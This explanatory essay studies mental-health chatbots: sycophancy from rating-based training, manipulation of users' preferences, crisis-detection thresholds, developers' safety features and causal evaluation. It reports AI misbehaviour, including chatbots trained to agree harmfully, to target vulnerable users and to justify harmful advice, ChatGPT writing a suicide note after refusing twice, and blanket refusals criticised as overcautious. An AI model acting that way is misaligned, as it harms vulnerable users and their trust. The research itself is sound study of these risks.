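Later work supports parts of the result. The GPT-4o update suggests that real users' ratings can push a deployed model towards harmful agreement, and Shapira and colleagues explain how training amplifies a preference for such agreement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with human participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far they change people's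 beliefs and behaviour, because the techniques may not work. Williams and colleagues point out that repeating the original experiment with real users would be costly and ethically doubtful, so the finding that a chatbot learns to target vulnerable people still rests on simulations.

### When a system can change what a person wants

Even honest ratings from well-informed users would leave a problem, because conversations can change what people want. A lonely user who wants friends might become satisfied by making some, or by no longer wanting any company except the chatbot's. Maximising satisfaction does not favour the first outcome over the second, which may be easier to achieve.

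Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this problem into mathematics. They write θ for everything that affects how a person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value of a conversation is then:

U = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + R_θ(step 3) + …

R_θ is the value of a step to a person in condition θ. The formula sets a clear goal if θ never changes, but if the system can change θ, the developer must decide which version of the person judges each step.

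In one published example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, a man who does not want to see them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If Bob judges every step as he experiences it, the total is positive from the third exposure on, so a system that plans three steps ahead to maximize that total will convert him.

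Letting the original Bob judge everything would prevent this, but a person's original preferences can themselves be harmful. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. Letting the final version of the person judge is even riskier, because a system could do anything as long as the person approved in the end.

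The researchers compare eight such rules and find that each either permits unwanted influence or can prevent the system from doing much. A developer therefore cannot work out what to build from the instruction "satisfy the user's preferences." Forbidding all influence would not work in mental health care, since many people start therapy to change how they think and what they want.

### Four possible targets

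Suppose Nadia, who has social anxiety, asks a chatbot on Thursday to write an excuse for missing her sister's engagement party on Saturday. In January she told it that she wanted to finish her thesis by the end of the month and asked it to hold her to that. The chatbot could aim for at least four things, and they lead to different replies.

| Target | What the chatbot would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
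| Relief now | Write the excuse and tell her that staying at home is fine | Avoiding the party may keep her fear alive |
| Fewer symptoms later | Plan a short visit so that she can practise staying while anxious | Her life contains more than her symptoms |
| Her own stated goal | Write the excuse, then help her plan a Saturday of work on the thesis | She set the goal before she knew about the party |
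| What she would endorse on reflection | Help her think through what the party means to her, and perhaps suggest telling her sister about the anxiety | Nobody can observe what she would conclude |

Users' ratings mostly measure relief. Nadia will probably give the excuse a thumbs-up on Thursday, whatever she thinks of it on Sunday. Symptoms are easier for an outsider to measure, but a system designed only to reduce them might send her to any crowded room rather than to her sister's party in particular. Following her stated goal respects her authority over her own life, but Charlie's case shows how an old instruction can hold a person back.

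Of the four, reflection seems the best ideal but the worst training target. Asking Nadia a month later whether she approves of what the chatbot did is only a rough substitute, because she might also approve of a chatbot that had talked her out of caring about her sister. Asking her beforehand, when she is calm, and raising the conflict openly when it arises would be better. The chatbot could remind her of the thesis, mention that avoidance can prolong anxiety, and ask what she wants to do about her sister, though she may find this more tiresome than a well-written excuse.

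### Alternatives to rewarding approval

The narrowest remedy is to keep the ratings but subtract points when a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a penalty can stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. They have not yet measured how well it preserves the benefits of that training in practice. The penalty requires a program that detects when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the error. That is hard when the program has only the user's account of a quarrel, and a crude detector could also penalise sympathy for the user's feelings.

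A more ambitious approach rewards later outcomes, such as how the person is doing next month. This would penalize a reply that soothes someone tonight but leaves them worse off by the weekend. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored a longer time horizon for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later reduces trust.

The main difficulty is finding out which replies caused the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change to a chatbot's replies raises average well-being scores by 0.1 points after a month, and that scores have a standard deviation of 5 across people. A randomised test would need about 40,000 people in each group (16 × (5 ÷ 0.1)²) to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run that test, but the average would not show which reply helps which person.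 Training on longer-term outcomes also gives a system more time to influence the user, for instance by teaching them to expect less from life and report greater contentment.

Some objectives address this danger directly by excluding gains the system makes by changing the user. One version scores the conversation by the preferences the person would have had without the system. Another allows only behaviour that lets the person's preferences develop as they would have without it. Both require knowing what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. They also rule out helping people change for the better in ways they would not have managed alone.

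Carroll and colleagues propose a less restrictive rule, under which the system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider themselves at least as well off with the system as without it. The rule would allow help with insomnia that no version of the user would regret. But it gives every version a veto, so if a severely depressed user considers treatment pointless, the chatbot may have to do nothing, even though the same user, once recovered, would be grateful for the help. In the example of Bob, the rule permits only inaction.

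Finally, developers can measure welfare separately from engagement. They would still track how much people use and enjoy the chatbot, but would not treat these figures as evidence that it helps them. This would have been useful in April 2025, when popularity in a trial outweighed the testers' doubts. But someone must define welfare, and a company that earns money from frequent use has an interest in a definition that rises with use. Even if the measure is honest, a model trained on it may learn to raise its score without helping people.

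### A proposal to act on the user's state

In their May 2026 preprint, *You Are in Control of Your State*, Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee make this separation one of six requirements for a system that tracks people's states. They start from the observation that the same comment can lead a student to rewrite an essay one week and give up the next. They attribute the difference to her state, which includes biological, physiological and psychological factors. They argue that a system can improve outcomes by intervening on the state at the right moment, and that the timing matters more than the content.

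People's responses plausibly depend on their states, but the preprint by Biswas and colleagues adds little evidence. They observed more than 200,000 users of a commercial platform in India over 24 months, about 70 per cent of them students. They collected no clinical measurements or data on sleep or heart rate, and they report no effect sizes. Many of their charts show illustrative values instead of measurements. They say well-timed prompts worked better, but the platform set the timing, so the people who received prompts at good moments may already have been doing better.

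Some of their proposed tests are also weaker than they suggest. They predict that responses to the same kind of event will vary more within a person than between people, but measurement error could produce the same pattern, as it could in the Reddit estimates of Harry and colleagues. The claim about timing remains a hypothesis until someone runs the better test they also propose, which would randomise the timing and the content of prompts independently.

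The title's claim that people can control their outcomes goes well beyond this evidence, and the researchers say they do not claim that any specific intervention works. Two of the three researchers co-founded and partly own the company that runs the platform, and patent applications cover the methods.

Biswas and colleagues consider conscious reasoning usually the least efficient place to intervene. They prefer to act on sleep, the body or attention at moments when a person is easiest to influence. A system that looks for such moments could use them to give harmless advice, such as going to bed earlier, but it could also use them to sell a subscription. The researchers acknowledge that the same tool could be used to increase engagement instead of welfare.

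### Can a system know a person well without manipulating them?

To treat someone with care, a chatbot needs to know if they are lonely, frightened or easily persuaded, but that knowledge also reveals which appeals will work on them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends that models learn what each individual wants, but acknowledges that a model that understands a user's emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to those vulnerabilities. Over time, the model could also shift what the user wants in a profitable direction while appearing to serve their wishes.

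Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a short description of the user can make a model more agreeable. They gave 14 models messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so knowing about the user does not have to make a model much more sycophantic. The users were invented and the messages were deliberately difficult, so the figures do not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

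Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers withhold the profile, or summarise it differently, when a message needs correcting. This could work for a question about history, but it is riskier when a user with bipolar disorder announces an expensive plan, because the profile is what shows that the plan needs questioning.

Carroll and colleagues argue against building systems without a model of their own influence. A chatbot affects its users whether or not the developer models the effect, and deliberate manipulation is already fairly easy, since a developer only has to reward it. Avoiding unwanted influence is harder and requires some way to predict it. This is a good argument for modelling how replies affect people, but a weaker one for storing a detailed record of each user's vulnerabilities, which the developer may not need for that purpose.

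Openness may also protect users. Biswas and colleagues think users are entitled to know what a recommendation acts on, what evidence supports it and which objective it serves. A chatbot's own explanation would not be enough, because the one Williams and colleagues trained readily justified harmful advice as good for the user. Outsiders would need to see what the developer rewarded the chatbot for.

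They would also need to test how the chatbot treats different people, because an average across all users can hide harm to a few. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversations used in training, which usually only the developer can do. An outside tester could send the same message with different descriptions of the sender and compare the replies. Good replies also vary from person to person, so someone would still have to judge whether each difference serves the user or only wins their approval.

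## What should a system do when it cannot tell how much danger a person is in?

A chatbot trained to put its users' welfare above their approval often still cannot tell whether a user is in danger. It has to reply anyway, and it may miss someone who needs help or treat an ordinary bad evening as an emergency.

### How many users show signs of danger

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In September 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR (2026) estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, but it still relied on OpenAI's data from the previous autumn. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's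 *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so 0.15 per cent would be over 1.5 million people.

OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. If, hypothetically, its program had wrongly counted 0.05 per cent of the users who showed no such signs, a third of the 0.15 per cent would be mistakes. The estimate also includes many people who will never act on their thoughts.

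### What a detector's flag is worth

Imagine a detector that catches 90 per cent of the users in danger and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Both rates are invented, and the example treats OpenAI's 0.15 per cent as the true share of users in danger. For every million users, the results would be:

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
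| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only about 12 per cent of the flags are right (1,350 ÷ 11,335). The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but so few users are in danger that most of its flags are false alarms.

Catching more cases would barely change this. If the detector found 99 per cent of the users in danger, 13 per cent of its flags would be right. Cutting the share of users not in danger who are wrongly flagged from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of correct flags to 57 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

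More evidence about the user can reduce both kinds of error, since a request that looks harmless today may look alarming beside something the user wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In the company's own tests on difficult cases, where signs of suicide or self-harm emerged over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent, but it did not give the rates before and after. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors.

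### The threshold for acting

Whether a 12 per cent chance of danger justifies a response depends on the costs of the two errors. Write p for the probability that the user is in danger, F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss. Acting is better when the expected cost of doing nothing is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)

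If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for responding is a 1 in 51 chance of danger, or about 2 per cent. The average user's chance is 0.15 per cent, but a flagged user's is well above the threshold. A developer who accepts these numbers should therefore have the system respond to every flag, even though nearly nine in ten are false alarms.

This calculation assumes that acting prevents the harm, but people may not follow a referral. If a response helps only one in ten of the people in danger who receive it, the average harm it prevents per person in danger falls from 50F to 5F, and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. A flag would then no longer be enough to justify responding.

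The usual referral may have little effect. Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable association between suggestions of professional or crisis support and whether people contacted a professional or someone they trusted. People who received suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. However, participants were recalling a year of conversations, and people with good friends may be more likely both to receive that suggestion and to follow it. The result is still a reason to test more specific referrals.

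### Several responses instead of one alarm

The threshold also depends on what the system does, because a false alarm does very little harm if the system only asks a question, but a great deal if it brings the police to someone's door. The table gives invented ratios for four responses. Each ratio compares the harm of withholding the response from someone in danger with the harm of giving it to someone who is not.

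| Response | Cost ratio | Use it above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicidal thoughts | 200 | 0.5% |
| Stay, listen and suggest specific help | 50 | 2% |
| Offer a live connection to a trained person | 10 | 9% |
| Alert someone without the user's agreement | 1 | 50% |

A 12 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify the first three responses but not the fourth. Asking first makes sense because it takes little time and the answer changes the estimate. Suppose 60 per cent of the flagged users in danger and 2 per cent of the other flagged users answer yes to a direct question (these figures are also invented). A yes raises the probability of danger to 80 per cent, and a no lowers it to about 5 per cent. After a no, the chatbot can drop the live connection but should keep listening and mention where help is available.

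A single alarm is not enough when a system cannot tell how much danger a person is in. Alerting someone at a 2 per cent risk exposes thousands of people to an intervention they do not need, while a threshold of 50 per cent leaves most of the people in danger without help.

An alarm can also lead users to hide their thoughts, as the prospect of a phone call did in Knorr and Ammerman's study. If fear of an alarm led a third of the users in danger to stop showing signs, the hypothetical detector would miss 600 people per million instead of 150.

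### The argument against automatic refusal

Some chatbots readily answer a mild question about sadness but respond to signs of a crisis with a refusal or a standard referral to a crisis line. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that this design mainly protects developers from liability. They share Leibowicz and Saltz's concern for users who have no other support, and add that a refusal can discourage people from seeking help again. A teenager who reveals distress for the first time may take a templated reply to mean that opening up was a mistake, and an adult who is referred to a crisis line may already have had a bad experience with one.

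As an alternative, Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that chatbots act like community helpers, such as teachers, religious leaders and peers who have learned to notice warning signs, listen and connect people to support. Such a chatbot would ask directly about the level of risk and respond in proportion. It would stay in the conversation during a referral and work out a feasible next step with the user, perhaps by rehearsing a call to a crisis line. They also want regulators to consider protecting developers who follow agreed guidelines from some liability.

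The proposal fits the threshold calculation well, but it comes from a commentary, and Kaveladze and colleagues have not tested such a chatbot. Unlike a chatbot, a teacher who worries about a pupil can look for them the next morning. Seven of the paper's contributors work or worked for Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in lighter liability, and two work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

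Research on users' experience supports part of the criticism. Some users in the interview studies mentioned earlier felt rejected by sudden refusals, and Varadarajan and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which generic referrals overlooked users' circumstances and disrupted the support they had been getting. These accounts show that refusals can hurt, but they do not measure whether people were in more danger afterwards.

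### What people with suicidal thoughts want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked survey participants to rank six possible replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. About half of the participants had had such thoughts themselves in the past year. Their favourite reply acknowledged the person before showing standard crisis resources, and it ranked ahead of showing the resources at once. Participants were divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22 per cent ranked first and 25 per cent ranked last.

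People with more acute problems want less escalation, as reported earlier, but the group at highest risk was on average nearly indifferent to it, not opposed. Participants without recent suicidal thoughts ranked the three replies that offered resources or a human an average of 1.30 places above the three that continued the conversation. The gap was 0.54 places for those with suicidal thoughts and 0.07 for those with at least two markers of risk. The question was hypothetical, so the rankings cannot show what anyone would accept during a crisis.

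Some objections to human help were practical. About a fifth of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One said that if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's. Repeating the advice to see a professional does not address that fear. A chatbot could ask what makes contacting a professional difficult, explain what it would involve, and help the person write a short message to someone they consider safe.

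Participants also did not want endless sympathy, and they rejected flattery more firmly than any other behaviour they had encountered. Among those for whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important, 61 per cent said AI helped with this often or almost every time. That is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

### The argument for firm referral and limits

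Staying in the conversation also carries risks. In the same survey, people who had encountered chatbots that behaved like a therapist or encouraged them to keep talking tended to rely on AI more. AI was the only support for 16 per cent of participants, and 70 per cent of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The chatbots may have displaced other help, or these people may have had none. Either way, a conversation that soothes them may leave them just as isolated.

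In *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, says that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in risk assessment. A trained human can arrange care and find out whether it happened, which a chatbot that only talks cannot do. Kaveladze and colleagues accept much of this. They think a chatbot should recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects, and that younger children need stricter safeguards.

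Developers can resolve much of the disagreement about refusals by separating refusing a request from refusing to talk. A chatbot should not help someone harm themselves, however they phrase the request. It can refuse on very slight suspicion, since a novelist or researcher refused by mistake usually loses only a detail. It can then keep listening and asking questions. Fiction is still a weak point, because a user who asks for a story may only want a story or may be using it to get help with self-harm. Transluce found that newer models handle obvious crises much better but sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

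### Sophie Rottenberg and the limits of confidentiality

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR examined nearly 1,800 pages of her ChatGPT exchanges, shared by her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to turn the chatbot into a therapist named Harry. She told it about suicidal thoughts that she had kept from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist.

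Reiley's daughter stated the thoughts outright, so detecting them was not the main difficulty. ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a list of steps, including therapy, a safety plan and a crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Reiley says that her daughter could not act on much of the advice and that the chatbot never assessed her risk.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said she would first have asked what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before them. She also thought that Rottenberg's reluctance to tell her therapist needed exploring, and that the chatbot had missed Rottenberg's shame. A system that only lists sources of help will not find out why a person does not use them. The chatbot also refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one at the third request.

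Reiley believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and that her daughter might still be alive. That is plausible, but nobody can know, since Rottenberg might have kept silent anyway.

Her case also shows why confidentiality is difficult. Therapists generally keep what a client tells them private but may break confidence to protect a life. ChatGPT had no such arrangement at the time, so it told no one what Rottenberg wrote. If she had known it might alert her parents, she might have written less. An unexpected alert could have reached them in time, but other users would have learned from it to keep quiet. The fairest compromise is probably an advance directive in which the person chooses whom the system should alert and what it should tell them.

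### What the main developers do

OpenAI introduced such an arrangement fifteen months after Rottenberg's death. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring finds a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief message with the general reason but no transcript.

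The feature helps only people who have set it up. When NPR looked for it in September 2026, neither the reporter nor several other users had received a notice about it, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested that it belonged to another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot's nudge would persuade people who believe they are a burden to others. Wilcox pointed out that users can switch to another account, and that they may become more distressed if a contact declines the invitation.

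Wilcox would prefer a trained human to join the conversation, but the low base rate makes this expensive. With a billion weekly users, the hypothetical detector would produce more than 11 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them would take over 23,000 full-time staff. A company that wants human judgement at this scale has to either raise the threshold for review, which will miss more people, or ask users a question first so that reviewers see fewer false alarms.

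Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, relies on an offer of help that does little harm when it is not needed. A separate detection system displays a banner that the user can dismiss for about two hours. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* states that the company would rather offer unneeded support than miss someone, which is consistent with the threshold formula. The banner leads to crisis lines and a safety plan that takes about five minutes, and Anthropic sends no conversations to the organisations that provide these services. The company's published protocol says that Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns reported by users or third parties, but does not specify what staff may do in response.

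Google's Gemini offers different help depending on how serious the danger seems. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes one panel for users who may need information about mental health and another for a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. The crisis panel lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line at one touch, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation so that a person in distress doesn't have to scroll back to find it.

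Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announces alerts to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in four countries, sent after a review. Meta is also building a way to alert emergency services. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* explains that parents do not see the full conversation. ConnectSafely's chief executive endorsed the alerts in Meta's announcement, so ConnectSafely's account is not independent. A company needs much stronger evidence to alert emergency services than to show a banner, because a mistake could frighten a young person out of ever mentioning the subject again.

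OpenAI also alerts parents, but in a test of ChatGPT for Teens, alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Common Sense Media, a non-profit, ran the test with more than a dozen accounts, and only those with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics produced any alerts. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* notes that the institute behind the test receives money from the OpenAI Foundation, among others. OpenAI replied that safety alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media says that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links a teenager's account during a crisis may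 get no alert for hours.

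## How can anyone measure whether a system helped or harmed?

A developer can count how often a crisis banner appears or how many parents receive an alert, but neither count is evidence that the banner or alert made anyone safer. Finding out requires estimating its causal effect, and the easiest comparisons produce wrong estimates.

### Why heavy and light users are not comparable

Comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot is misleading because distress leads people to use it more. In this invented example, heavy use leaves everyone's distress score 2 points lower after a month than light use would, but severely distressed people are more likely to become heavy users.

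| | Heavy users | Their average score | Light users | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely distressed at the start | 140 | 14 | 60 | 16 |
| Mildly distressed at the start | 160 | 4 | 640 | 6 |
| Everyone | 300 | 8.7 | 700 | 6.9 |

In each of the first two rows, heavy users are 2 points better off than light users. When the two rows are combined, heavy users look 1.8 points worse off, because nearly half of them were severely distressed at the start, compared with 9 per cent of light users. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here initial distress, affects both use and outcome.

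Researchers can compare people who started with the same level of distress, but only if they have measured that distress well. Much of a person's condition can't be observed directly, and it may have changed since the last questionnaire. Bias can also make a system look more helpful than it is, for instance if the most depressed people use it less because they lack the energy to type.

Following the same people over time has a different flaw. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a month later without help. A chatbot that had no effect could therefore have thousands of users who improved after they started using it.

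A randomised trial avoids these problems by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in every respect, including those that nobody measured. The difference between their average outcomes then estimates:

average effect = average of (outcome with the chatbot − outcome without it)

This average cannot show which participants the chatbot helped. Randomisation also supports only the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. If a trial reports that participants who chatted more improved more, it is again comparing heavy with light users, because participants chose how much to chat. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reports that the agency's advisers agreed in November 2025 that the relationship between engagement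 and clinical outcomes may not be well understood.

### How the comparator changes the question

A trial's result also depends on its comparator, which is what the other group receives. Suppose depression scores fall by an average of 6 points among people who use a chatbot for eight weeks. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how large the chatbot's effect would look against four comparators.

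| Comparator | Fall in that group | Apparent effect | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 2 | 4 | Is the chatbot better than waiting for it? |
| Self-help program without a chatbot | 4.5 | 1.5 | Does the conversation add anything? |
| Sessions with a therapist | 7 | −1 | Can the chatbot match a therapist? |
| Whatever people would otherwise do | 3.5 | 2.5 | Would offering the chatbot improve on the present situation? |

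A waiting-list control group is inexpensive, and everyone in it eventually gets the chatbot. But people who know help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere, which makes the chatbot look better. The chatbot group also gets attention and a reason for hope, and either could improve people's mood regardless of what the chatbot writes. Researchers used a waiting list in the trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*). The FDA's advisers thought waiting lists may not be ideal for such trials.

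Comparison with a therapist is the most demanding test, but a chatbot that works less well than therapy can still be worth having for people who cannot find or afford a therapist. At the November meeting, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, said that digital tools help most when people receive no other care, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

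For policy makers, the most useful comparison is usually with what people would do without the new chatbot, though this varies between places and changes over time. If participants in the comparison group talk to ChatGPT about their problems, the trial measures the new chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT. A small difference could then mean that both help or that neither does.

Participants can tell which group they are in with any of these comparators, and most trials rely on participants' own reports of their symptoms. People who are pleased to get the new technology may report more improvement than they would otherwise. Using a rival program as the comparator reduces this problem only if participants find both programs about equally promising.

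### Can a counsellor take credit for a good conversation?

A trial of a whole chatbot can show that it helps without showing which of its replies help. Searching conversation logs for habits that are more common in conversations that end well often fails to show this too. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) explains why, using data from Crisis Text Line, where volunteer counsellors text people in crisis.

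Suppose 90 per cent of the people whom counsellor J talks to rate the conversation as helpful, and 80 per cent of those whom counsellor K talks to. J writes in a more cheerful tone. The gap between them has two parts:

observed gap = (J's result with J's texters − K's result with J's texters) + (K's result with J's texters − K's result with K's texters)

The first bracket is the effect of having J instead of K, and the second is how much easier J's texters were to help. If K would have reached 87 per cent with J's texters, J accounts for only 3 of the 10 points. (These numbers are invented.) But nobody observes how K would have done with J's texters.

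Circumstances at Crisis Text Line varied with the time of day. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28 per cent of conversations at their morning peak and 22 per cent in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75 per cent of conversations reached a proper close rather than ending when the texter fell silent, compared with 68 per cent between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who prefers nights could look more skilled just because of the hours they work.

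Counsellors choose their shifts, but within a shift the platform assigns texters to them more or less at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared counsellors only with others on the same shift, which should make the second bracket zero on average.

Even perfect random assignment would leave another problem, because counsellors react to the people they talk to. They write "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them, so the phrase is more common in good conversations but doesn't cause them. To separate a counsellor's habits from the texters' influence, the researchers measured habits in every second conversation and outcomes in the others. This works because texters rarely come back and the platform does not try to send them to the same counsellor, so it would not work for a chatbot that talks to the same person every night.

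The study covered the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. With both corrections, several apparent effects shrank or disappeared. Counsellors with longer conversations had seemed far better at reaching a proper close, but a conversation is cut short when the texter abandons it. Most of the apparent benefit of a cheerful tone also disappeared, perhaps because counsellors are more cheerful with people who are easier to help. Counsellors who tended to write longer messages, or whose wording was closer to the texter's, still received better ratings.

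These effects were small. Zhang and colleagues used counsellors' past habits to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would get better ratings, and were right 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a simulation, giving each shift's conversations to the quarter of counsellors with the highest predicted ratings improved ratings in 74 per cent of shifts, but this did not account for the strain of the extra work on those counsellors.

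The assignment was also not perfectly random, because the platform gives priority to clear cases of suicidal thoughts. Texters rated only 29 per cent of conversations, and even a complete set of ratings would measure only approval.

For chatbot developers, the most important caveat is that the study concerns which counsellor to assign, not what to teach one. Longer messages may be a sign of eloquence or care, in which case telling a counsellor to write more would achieve nothing, so the study gives developers no reason to train a chatbot to write more. But developers can create two versions of a chatbot that differ in one habit and assign them to users at random, which a crisis line can hardly do with its counsellors.

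### Randomising many times within one person

A micro-randomised trial takes this further by randomising repeatedly within each person. At every decision point, such as the start of an evening conversation, the program picks one of two kinds of reply at random and then records an outcome soon afterwards. Averaged over all people and decision points, the effect is:

effect of A compared with B = average outcome after A − average outcome after B

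If the program picks reply A more often in some situations than in others, researchers have to use its selection probabilities to weight the outcomes. Since each person receives both kinds of reply, stable differences between people distort the comparison far less than in a small ordinary trial.

In the earlier invented example, starting distress the next evening was 0.4 points higher after reassurance than after coaching. If starting distress otherwise changes from one evening to the next with a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 400 evenings of each reply (16 × (2 ÷ 0.4)²) for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap. Twenty-seven people could provide those 800 evenings in a month, if the changes on different evenings are roughly independent.

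Such a trial can also show when a reply helps. Researchers could compare the effect of coaching after a short night's sleep with its effect after a normal one, or randomise the timing of a prompt separately from its content, as Biswas and colleagues propose.

A trial that randomizes each reply estimates the effect of one reply on top of a random mixture of earlier ones. It cannot show what six months of nothing but coaching would do, because people may get bored with coaching or get better at using it. Measuring that takes an ordinary trial, which assigns each person to one approach throughout. Randomizing each reply also requires researchers to ask about the outcome often, and people who answer several surveys a day may start to hide things, as Knorr and Ammerman's participants did. Both options must also be acceptable, so researchers should not randomize whether to ask a user in apparent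 danger about suicidal thoughts.

### What counts as getting better

Many trials measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate how often nine problems, such as low mood and poor sleep, have bothered them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5 points, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21.

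A statistically significant change on these scales may be too small for anyone to notice. With 2,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 5, a difference of half a point would easily be significant. Researchers often treat a change of about 5 points on the PHQ-9 as one that matters to a patient. This is only a rule of thumb, since a person who starts at 6 would have to lose nearly every symptom to improve by 5 points. A trial is easier to interpret if it also reports how many people in each group improved by at least that much.

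Scores also vary by chance, so not every rise is a deterioration, which means a worsening beyond measurement error. A common formula for the smallest change that counts is:

1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

Reliability is a measure, from 0 to 1, of how consistent scores are when nothing has changed. With a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, the threshold is about 5.5 points, so a rise of 6 would count as deterioration but a rise of 5 would not.

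The last question of the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm. Users may understate such thoughts if a chatbot responds to their answers, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. One of the FDA's advisers asked whether chatbots had administered the questionnaire in the studies that Pearson's institute reviewed. Pearson said that the method varied, but that people typically filled it in by themselves on a screen.

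The advisers wanted trials to measure more than PHQ-9 scores, including how people function in daily life and how often a device misses safety events. Someone's score may fall because they have stopped attempting anything that makes them anxious, and a question about work or friends could reveal this.

### People who leave and people who get worse

People who find a chatbot useless or upsetting can simply stop opening it. Suppose 100 people start, and the 60 who finish the trial improve by 6 points on average, while the 40 who leave improve by only 1. The true average is 4 points, but a researcher who counts only those who finished will report 6. If people on the waiting list improved by 3 points, the chatbot's effect would look three times as large as it is. (These numbers are invented.)

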